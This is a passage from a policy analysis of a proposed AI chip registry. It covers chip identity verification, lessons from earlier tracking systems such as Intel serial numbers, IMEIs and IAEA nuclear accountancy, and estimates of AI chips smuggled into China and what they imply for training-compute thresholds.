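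It is unclear what an outside inspector could verify on Huawei's Ascend chips. If each chip had its own key, Huawei would presumably issue the certificates, and foreign governments would have to trust Huawei just as China would have to trust Nvidia. TSMC's list would not include chips made in Chinese factories.

Older chips are another gap because Nvidia added security features gradually and introduced its full confidential mode with the H100. Shavit points out that many chips already in use lack the necessary hardware and may be impossible to upgrade. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was considering location software for the H100's generation and the one before it, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. For chips without keys, inspectors could record ECIDs and perhaps software fingerprints on their first visit. This would let them recognise the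 same chips later, but not prove where the chips had been before that visit.

A security expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warns that someone might extract the secrets from a discarded chip and use them to disguise another. When an owner reports that a chip has been destroyed, the registry should ask the maker to revoke its certificate, so that any later reply with the same key fails.

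### Tests that could settle the question

A regulator could give independent laboratories a batch of H100s and newer chips and ask them to measure the time, money and equipment needed to extract the first key, and then each additional one. The figures for additional keys matter more for training-run rules, because a developer would have to copy thousands of keys. The regulator should share the results with chipmakers but keep the methods secret.

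The same chips could show whether tamper evidence works. Inspectors would examine 100 tampered chips mixed with 100 intact ones, without knowing which were which. If they identified all 100 tampered chips, the regulator could be 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than 3% of chips attacked by the same methods. The intact chips would show how often inspectors falsely accused honest owners of tampering.

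Fingerprinting needs a much larger trial. Researchers would need about 30,000 error-free checks on different chips to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one check in 10,000 goes wrong. They should repeat the measurements over at least a year, after moving and restarting the chips, and include unregistered chips that the software should reject. Other teams should meanwhile try to imitate the fingerprints.

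To check TSMC's list, inspectors could pick chips at random in data centres, read their IDs and ask TSMC to prove that each one was in the tree. If about 3,800 chips in a row passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.08% of the chips in those data centres were missing from the list. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would need 0.08% of 10 million H100s. The result would not apply to chips in data centres that the inspectors did not know about.

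## What earlier tracking systems achieved

Even if every AI chip could prove its identity, a registry would depend on chipmakers, distributors and data-centre operators to report what they bought, sold and scrapped. Governments and companies have tried to keep similar records of computer processors, medical devices, mobile phones and plutonium. US officials have also followed some exported AI chips through site visits and hidden trackers.

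### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its new processor for personal computers, would carry a unique serial number. The factory would write the number into the chip, and any program on the computer could read it. High's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000), a briefing for PC makers, suggested that companies could use the number to track their computers and that websites could check it alongside a password.

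Intel said it was not storing the Pentium III's serial numbers, so no central register existed. Privacy groups feared that websites would create one by reading the number and pooling what they knew about each user. Three groups called for a boycott, and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*, Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation joined the Center in filing further material. Few customers complained directly. Intel received a hundred or so queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day about a fault in its Pentium chip in 1994. Intel still gave users software to switch the number off, and then made "off" the default.

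The number was also of little use for security, because a website had to trust whatever number the user's computer sent back (Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared this to a shop that asks customers for their identity-card number but is not allowed to look at the card. An H100 avoids the problem by signing its reply with a secret key.

In spring 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have a serial number. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) reported that a spokesman denied privacy groups had forced the decision but admitted to "an element of negativity". Security companies had not adopted the number. Microsoft had never used it and knew of no software company that had. An anonymous Intel source was franker, saying in a news story reposted by the mailing list Politech (2000) that the security gains "were not sufficient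 to overcome the bad rep it would give us".

Schneier thought the only good use for Intel's processor serial number was tracking stolen chips, which Intel had ruled out. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, and a database of stolen serial numbers would have let computer makers and resellers check a chip before buying it. A buyer holding the chip could read its number with trusted software, which a website checking a remote computer could not do. An AI chip registry could work the same way if honest buyers refused any chip whose seller was not its registered owner.

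The comparison with AI chips is weakest on privacy. Pentium IIIs were in people's homes, while most AI chips are in company data centres, where an identifier reveals nothing about anyone's browsing. But Intel's experience shows that an identifier achieves little if nobody has to use it. Almost no one would miss Intel's scheme, so a little bad publicity was enough to end it.

### Identifiers for medical devices

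The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal power that Intel lacked, and in 2013 it ordered manufacturers to put a unique device identifier on the label and packaging of most medical devices, from surgical masks to pacemakers. One part of the identifier gives the manufacturer and model, and the other gives production details such as the lot number.

Manufacturers must also enter their products in a public database. The database held 5,083,948 records on 1 May 2026, according to the National Library of Medicine, which publishes it. FDA's *GUDID Records and Submission Compliance Dates* (2025) shows that the companies with entries in December 2025 included 7,681 in the United States and 1,508 in China. About 29% of the records concerned implants and related products.

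However, each of these records describes a model, not an individual device. FDA's *Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID)* explains that the database leaves out production details. A surgeon can use it to find out what kind of pacemaker a label refers to, but not how many of them exist or which patients have them. An equivalent database of AI chips would have an entry for the H100 but no record of who owned the chips.

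Finding a particular patient's device depends on hospitals recording its identifier, and most do not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) that health records and insurance claims generally omit the identifiers. Doctors' groups complained of the extra work and the lack of a consistent way to record them. The FDA can require manufacturers to print identifiers, but it cannot require hospitals to scan them. Certified health-record software has had to include a field for implant identifiers, although nobody has to fill it in. ONC, the federal office that sets the software standards, lists the requirement to include that field for removal in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

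The gaps have delayed the safety system that the identifiers were meant to support. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to search medical records for early signs of dangerous devices. Twelve years later the agency was still preparing to monitor its first two types of device. Its partner organisation had signed up one of the 14 potential data suppliers it had approached. In pilot projects without identifiers, researchers took much longer to find patients with a given device, and some struggled to find enough to continue.

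Hospitals also record the identifiers more often for expensive devices. Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst, said some hospitals record them for implants such as heart valves but that nobody collects them for surgical mesh or staples (ICIJ's *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices*). This is mildly encouraging for AI chips, since owners have more reason to track a $40,000 processor than surgical mesh or staples.

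Other countries have had similar trouble linking their records. In South Korea, Choi and colleagues found that only 32.62% of 42,171 insurance claim codes had a registered device identifier, according to *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system*. There were 53 identifiers per claim code on average, so insurers often could not tell from the code which product a patient had received. China is trying to link identifiers to payment. Staff are supposed to scan a product when it arrives, when it leaves the storeroom, when they use it and when they settle the bill. This gives hospitals a financial reason to scan, much as OHGOOD's plan to refund deposits in instalments would for owners of registered chips.

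Identifiers are useful where hospitals record them. One provider told the FDA's partner organisation that identifiers helped staff find recalled devices and affected patients faster and with much less effort. That matters because American manufacturers recalled devices 3,934 times in the five fiscal years to 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

Hospitals left pacemaker records incomplete because filling them in was a nuisance and the law did not require it. They had no motive to hide the devices. Honest chip owners would be just as indifferent to a registry, and a few dishonest ones would also hide their chips.

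### Phone numbers that thieves can copy

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). Eight digits identify the model, six identify the individual phone and the last is used to detect typing errors. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, allocates the model codes and runs a shared list of stolen phones. When a phone connects to a network, the operator can ask for its IMEI, compare it with the list and refuse service if the phone is on it.

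Most phones identify themselves to an operator every day, because a phone is not much use without a network. This is a big advantage over a hospital's records, which depend on someone remembering to scan each item. An air-gapped AI cluster would escape this kind of automatic check.

A phone reports its IMEI without proving that it is genuine, which is the weakness Schneier saw in Intel's number. Thieves with the right software can replace a blocked IMEI with a clean one. Britain made this a crime in 2002, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the practice continued around the world. In 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut said that more than 13,500 phones were using a single IMEI. If AI chips' identifiers were as easy to copy, one registered identifier could cover more chips than the 7,900 H100s needed for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP.

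A mobile network operator can detect a copied phone identification number when it appears in two places at once, and a chip registry could detect copied keys the same way if it pinged chips often. This check fails if a thief copies the number of a phone no longer in use. Similarly, a smuggler might reuse the key of a scrapped chip if nobody had revoked its certificate.

At the end of 2009, India also ordered operators to disconnect phones that had no valid IMEI, which affected about 25 million phones. The industry let owners have a genuine IMEI installed for a small fee. Governments might need a similar amnesty for AI chips that are too old to have signing keys, although some owners would use it to register smuggled chips.

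Blocklists have not stopped phone theft. Metropolitan Police figures show about 80,000 phones stolen in London in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2020. In October 2025 the force said it suspected one gang of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China within a year. A British blocklist does little to reduce a phone's value in a country whose mobile operators do not use the list. A chip registry would have the same weakness if Chinese data centres could buy and run unregistered chips without penalty.

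Remote locking seems to have worked better than the blocklist, at least at first. In 2013 Apple introduced a lock that stops anyone from reactivating a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Within about a year, officials reported that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. The lock made a stolen phone less useful wherever the thief took it, whereas the blocklist worked abroad only if foreign operators cooperated. This is a problem for supporters of a simple chip registry, because the more effective measure was a kind of kill switch, which Nvidia and many of its customers strongly oppose in AI chips. However, the phone's owner controlled Apple's lock, while a government would presumably control one meant to enforce training rules.

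### Nuclear material accountancy

The IAEA runs the most demanding of these systems. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them and to let the agency check its nuclear material. Operators measure the uranium and plutonium at each site and record every delivery and shipment. Their governments pass the records to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the material at the site.

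The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. To see whether that much could be missing, accountants use a simple balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

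Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone stole it. A reprocessing plant dissolves plutonium in acid, some of it sticks to the tanks and pipes, and every measurement has an error.

If the typical overall error at this plant were 1% of a year's receipts, or 80 kg, a difference of 10 kg would be meaningless. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times the typical error, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The IAEA therefore does not rely on the annual balance alone at such plants. It also measures more often, seals containers and uses cameras to watch the places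 where material could leave.

In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that records and measurements at the Tokai reprocessing plant differed by 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of everything the plant had separated since 1977. The government later reduced the figure to 59 kg by recalculating how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed. There was no evidence of theft, but it took decades of records to explain most of the difference. The remaining 59 kg was more than seven "significant quantities", the International Atomic Energy Agency's unit for the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear weapon.

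Inspectors have also caught a government lying. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it admitted. The agency could not force the country to explain the discrepancy, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

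The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq, where it missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the declared material in order. They discovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, partly in buildings close to the ones they had been visiting. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. A chip registry that audited only registered chips would miss unregistered ones, just as the inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared programme.

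AI chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium because an inspector can count them, like the sealed fuel assemblies at an ordinary nuclear power station, each of which has its own serial number. If an owner's records show that it started with 100,000 chips, bought 8,000 and sold 3,000, the inspector should find exactly 105,000. Measurement error can't explain a shortfall, so either chips are missing or the records are wrong.

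In other ways, the IAEA's job is easier than tracking chips. Most nuclear material stays at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, and companies rarely resell it to strangers. Radiation and microscopic traces can reveal secret nuclear work long afterwards, while a cluster of AI chips leaves little behind once its owner removes it. If all the plutonium is still in its container, nobody has used it in a bomb, but someone can use a chip to train an unreported model without moving it.

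The cost of tracking AI chips looks manageable. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards and makes about 3,000 inspections and similar visits. The same budget spread over 10 million AI chips would come to €15 per chip a year, well under 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 chip.

### Site visits and hidden trackers for AI chips

American officials already use end-use checks to monitor exported AI chips. In these checks, an officer from BIS or a US embassy visits a foreign buyer to see whether controlled goods are where the export paperwork says they should be. BIS carried out about 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, covering every kind of controlled product. One visit can cover thousands of chips if they are in the same building, so even a few hundred visits to large data centres would be valuable. But an officer without a list of chip identifiers may be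 unable to tell whether the chips there are the ones the exporter shipped.

The checks have worked better since BIS began penalizing companies when their governments block visits. China requires visits to be arranged through its commerce ministry, which for years delayed many of them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, it would put that company on a list that makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it could move the company to a much stricter list. By December Chinese officials had allowed enough checks for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from the milder list. Arranged visits still give a dishonest company time to prepare, and the 2026 inspector general's report found that BIS did not always follow up on the checks it had ordered.

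BIS officers usually see the chips only after they arrive. Reuters reported on 13 August 2025 that US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments to follow the chips in transit (reprinted by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). People in the supply chain said the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

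US agents have put trackers in export-controlled shipments since at least 1985, when customs officers intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and placed one inside. According to Reuters' sources, agents sometimes install trackers with administrative approval and sometimes get a warrant, which makes the results easier to use in court. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that they always need either a warrant or the company's consent. It also quotes Nvidia's denial that it installs secret trackers in its products.

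Reuters could not establish how often agents had used the trackers in chip investigations or when they had started, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well they worked. Smugglers knew about the trackers, and two China-based resellers said they routinely searched diverted servers for them. Other resellers had filmed themselves or colleagues removing some. In a US criminal case that month, an affidavit described one suspect telling another to check servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips carefully for trackers.

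A tracker is separate from the chip, so a smuggler can throw the tracker away and keep the chip. In an investigation, a tracker can lead agents to a warehouse they did not know about, and one good lead can justify the effort. A regulator could not use trackers to count chips, since agents track only the shipments they already suspect.

### Duties, motives and checks

The systems differ most in who has to report and who checks the reports:

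| System | Duty to report | Holder's reason to cooperate | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel serial number | None | Very little | None |
| Medical device identifiers | Manufacturers list each model, but hospitals need not record its use | Easier recalls | FDA oversees manufacturers |
| Phone blocklists | Usually none when a phone changes hands | Owners want stolen phones blocked | Networks, when a phone connects |
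| Nuclear accountancy | Operators and governments report every change | Access to nuclear trade, and fear of sanctions | IAEA inspectors |
| End-use checks | Exporters file paperwork, and some resales need a licence | Continued access to American goods | BIS visits selected buyers |

The medical system is the clearest evidence that a reporting duty has to cover every transfer. Manufacturers were required to report and filled a database with five million entries, but reporting was optional for hospitals, which left most of their records blank. A chip law that applied only to Nvidia's first sale would probably identify the first buyers well, but its records would become less accurate with each resale. US law has a model for going further. Convergence Analysis cites the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control US weapons exports, as a precedent for requiring manufacturers to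 register and for tracing what they sell.

A legal duty needs to be backed by pressure to comply. End-use checks in China became easier to arrange after BIS threatened companies' access to American goods, and nuclear suppliers generally refuse to sell to countries without full IAEA safeguards. Nvidia could exert similar pressure by refusing to repair or update unregistered chips. Inspectors are still needed to catch owners who lie to keep their access, as North Korea did.

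### How much error a chip registry could tolerate

None of these systems has been shown to keep records accurate to within 0.08%. A registry of 10 million H100s would need that accuracy to rule out a hidden year-long run of 10^26 FLOP by counting chips alone. Even the 1% error in the plutonium example would leave 100,000 of those chips unaccounted for.

This comparison is a little unfair, because a developer needs the missing chips in one cluster, or at least in clusters that can work together. If 1,000 honest owners each lose track of 100 chips through clerical errors, the total is also 100,000, but none of them has enough for a large run. The regulator should therefore look at each owner's error as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, an H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the missing chips could do this much training:

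| Owner's registered H100s | Training in a year with 0.1% missing | Training in a year with 1% missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

For an owner with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% is tolerable under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but too high under the EU's threshold of 10^25. For an owner with a million chips, it is too high under both thresholds. The table also assumes that nobody combines missing chips from different owners. A smuggler who bought 100 "missing" chips from each of 79 companies would have enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and each company's error might look like careless bookkeeping.

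Errors are easier to resolve for chips than for plutonium because a regulator can count the chips again. Japan needed a long investigation to explain most of the missing plutonium at Tokai, and part of the explanation was still an estimate. If a data-centre operator is 100 chips short, a regulator can tell it to find the missing chips by their identifiers, produce repair or disposal records for them, or pay a penalty. If every owner had to do this, honest mistakes would gradually disappear from the register, and smugglers would find it harder to pass off missing chips as mistakes.

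The IAEA's significant quantity would also work well for chips. A regulator could set it at 790 H100s for the EU's threshold and 7,900 for California's, and investigate any owner or group of linked owners whose shortfall came close to that number. The IAEA also bases its deadline for detecting a loss on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Its goal is about a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A yearly count of chips might be enough for an owner that could lose 7,900 without anyone noticing, but it would be too slow for one that could lose 48,000, because that many chips would need only about 60 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

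## How many chips would escape the registry?

A regulator can find a shortfall of 7,900 H100s only among chips in its records. Four kinds of chip could be missing from them: chips bought before registration began, smuggled chips, chips from factories outside the agreement (chiefly China's), and consumer graphics cards, which most proposals exempt.

### Chips already in use

A new registry would start with no chips in it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents made up roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 57 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 7,900 would be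 0.014% of it.

Most of these chips should be easy to register. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States. Large cloud companies have little reason to hide their chips and have invoices for them, and the registry could check their declarations against the chipmakers' sales records. But if owners registered 99% of the 57 million chips, 570,000 would still be missing.

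### Estimates of smuggling into China

Smuggling shows how many chips can escape a control that a government is trying to enforce. CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

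CNAS had no direct count. Its researchers took figures from known cases, such as order sizes, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

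Epoch AI estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumptions were that reports are 80% accurate and that investigators detect 25% of the diverted computing power.

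A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the detection rate. Using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases lowers the total from 282,000 to about 190,000, and 80% of that is about 153,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% detection rate is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

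The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. This method gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Combining the two methods gave the estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

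Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips, close to the figure of over 450,000 that Tavenner cites. The number of H100-equivalents is higher because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, faster models. Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates for 2024 also roughly agree, but this is weaker support because Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, the difference would pay for 80,000 chips, although two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched for individual diverted shipments and identified only 50, worth $13.4 million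 in total. It said this almost certainly understated the true volume.

### What prosecutors have alleged

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that also charges Shuwei Shao (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

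Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 17 year-long runs of 10^26 FLOP each. However, the March indictment explicitly says only that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, reached China.

Other American cases are smaller. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, about 1,600 in the ALX Solutions case and 400 older A100s in the Janford Realtor case. Together these chips could perform about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, above the EU's threshold but below California's. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a company owner over servers worth more than $300 million. At $40,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 7,500 chips, almost enough for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP.

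Megaspeed, the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list, shows that even a chip's maker can struggle to account for its chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

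The December indictment alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI had treated the two as separate cases, so it may have counted some chips twice. If Nvidia is right that no Megaspeed chips are missing, the simplified estimate assuming 25% detection falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

Good records would also be useless if sellers ignored them. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "block list" and then sold it more than $800 million worth of chips, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026).

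### Chinese chips and TSMC's dies

The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The rest was legally imported or made in China. Without China's cooperation, a registry would have no reliable record of any chips inside the country. If a Chinese developer sold a model in Europe, the AI Office could not use the registry to check the developer's account of how it trained the model.

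Chinese factories supply a growing part of this stock. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If each had half the speed of an H100, they could complete 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each taking a year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's output.

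Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC, despite American rules meant to prevent it. In October 2024 TSMC said it had alerted US officials to a possible breach. Officials later told the think tank CSIS that Huawei had ended up with more than 2 million TSMC-made dies. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

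These dies came from the factory where supporters want registration to begin. A complete list of TSMC's production, even one protected by a public commitment, would have included all of them, but under the customers that placed the orders rather than Huawei. To prevent a repeat, officials would have to investigate customers and follow dies after they leave the factory.

### Consumer graphics cards

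Gaming cards are numerous but poorly suited to large training runs. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 has about a sixth of the H100's 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 47,000 of them to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. The developer would probably need many more, because the cards have less memory than H100s and much slower connections to one another. At 20% utilisation, it would need 95,000, and the cards alone would draw about 43 megawatts (MW).

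Exempting gaming cards therefore seems reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, a developer would need about 9,500 cards at 20% utilisation, which is more plausible. A regulator could exempt individual gamers and ask distributors to report bulk orders.

### Enough chips for a hidden run

The table compares several training runs with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The last run is the size of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model with the highest training-compute estimate in the data that Our World in Data published in December 2026.

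| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 660,000 | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 790 | 0.1% | 1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 1.2% | 10 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in 60 days | 48,000 | 7% | 60 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year | 75,000 | 11% | 94 MW |

The power figures come from the Super Micro case. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed over 100 MW. Divided by Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips, that is about 1.25 kW per chip, including its share of other equipment. H100s probably need slightly less.

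The comparison assumes that one developer can collect the chips, but many buyers of smuggled chips seem to be small. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. In a year, 300 H100s could perform only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold now in law. The largest single-customer order that CNAS describes was for 2,400 H100s, which could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That would be enough to break the EU's rule, but a developer would need more than three such orders to reach 10^26.

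However, some smuggled chips may be in large clusters. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for more than 80% of the chips on Epoch AI's list, although intermediaries may have divided them among many buyers. Deutscher also cites a Bloomberg report that a Megaspeed-linked data-centre campus in China contains smuggled Nvidia chips. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites.

Another objection, that a large cluster's electricity use would give it away, is convincing for the biggest runs. Grunewald points out that Thailand, where the Super Micro servers supposedly went, has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. A claim that one little-known company was using 100 MW of it should have looked suspicious. But a 10 MW cluster could pass for an ordinary data centre or a factory, and a 1 MW cluster is even easier to overlook. A developer that could wait a year could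 use a smaller cluster, so electricity records would be less likely to expose it than a developer in a hurry.

The smuggling figures are less informative about developers in California or France, who can buy H100s legally and have little use for chips in China unless they are willing to train there. The figures show that tens of thousands of chips can leave the approved supply chain, but how many would leave because of a registry depends on how much someone would pay to stay out of it.

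### Ghost chips and ageing stock

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned of a black market in "ghost chips", and smuggling under the export controls shows what would sustain one. Chinese buyers have sometimes paid up to twice the original price because they could not buy the chips legally, and selling them inside China is not a crime. CNAS estimated that smugglers made $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

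A registry alone would not stop anyone from buying a chip. Suppose an unregistered H100 cost $80,000 instead of $40,000. A developer would have to pay an extra $316 million for 7,900 of them to avoid publishing the documents that California requires, and few companies would think that worthwhile. Some might be tempted to evade the EU's threshold, which would take only 790 chips and an extra $32 million, about the maximum fine for a company with slightly over $1 billion in annual turnover.

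A treaty that banned large training runs would create much stronger demand for unregistered chips than today's reporting laws, because those chips might be a developer's only way to train a large model. The warning about ghost chips is therefore more serious for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted than for a registry that supports the reporting laws.

Shavit's reply to the problem of old chips was that they would matter less as newer ones arrived. Epoch AI's figures support him on the speed of the change. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the 2.6-fold in Li's more recent figure. Suppose makers register every new chip from now on, but nobody registers an old one:

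| Time after registration begins | Unregistered share at 2.6-fold growth | Unregistered share at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 30% |
| 2 years | 15% | 9% |
| 3 years | 6% | 3% |
| 4 years | 2% | 1% |

New supply is already much larger than the smuggled stock. The chip company Broadcom shipped Google AI chips, called TPUs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025. Josh You also found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

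Even as their share falls, the 57 million H100-equivalents, apart from those that break down, could still complete about 7,200 year-long runs of 10^26 FLOP. But such a run would become smaller relative to the largest ones. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued for three years, the largest run would be about 80 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's and would need almost 6 million H100s for a year. A developer with 75,000 unregistered H100s could match today's largest known run, but would by then be far behind the leaders.

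Shavit's reply therefore works if a rule is meant to monitor the most advanced models. It fails if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous regardless of what others have built, as Scher and colleagues would argue. It also doesn't help a regulator enforce a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because training runs on the old chips can still exceed it.

### How to measure the leak

With chip identifiers, investigators could estimate how much smuggling they detect instead of guessing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Investigators could do the same by counting the identifiers that two independent lists of smuggled chips have in common.

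Suppose court cases supply the identifiers of 20,000 smuggled chips, and officials then find a separate sample of 2,000 by a different route, such as buying from dealers. If 100 of the 2,000 were already on the court list, the court cases would have identified about 5% of all smuggled chips, so the total would be about 400,000, with a margin of error of about 20%. If 1,000 were on the list, the share would be 50% and the total about 40,000. The estimate would be too low if both lists mainly contained chips from the same large smuggling networks, so the second sample should include chips from small dealers.

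Chips bought before registration began need a different test. Makers could give the registry the identifiers of every AI chip they had sold, and owners could have a year to claim theirs. Officials would then trace the unclaimed chips to their last known buyers and look for any buyer, or group of linked buyers, with 790 or more of them.

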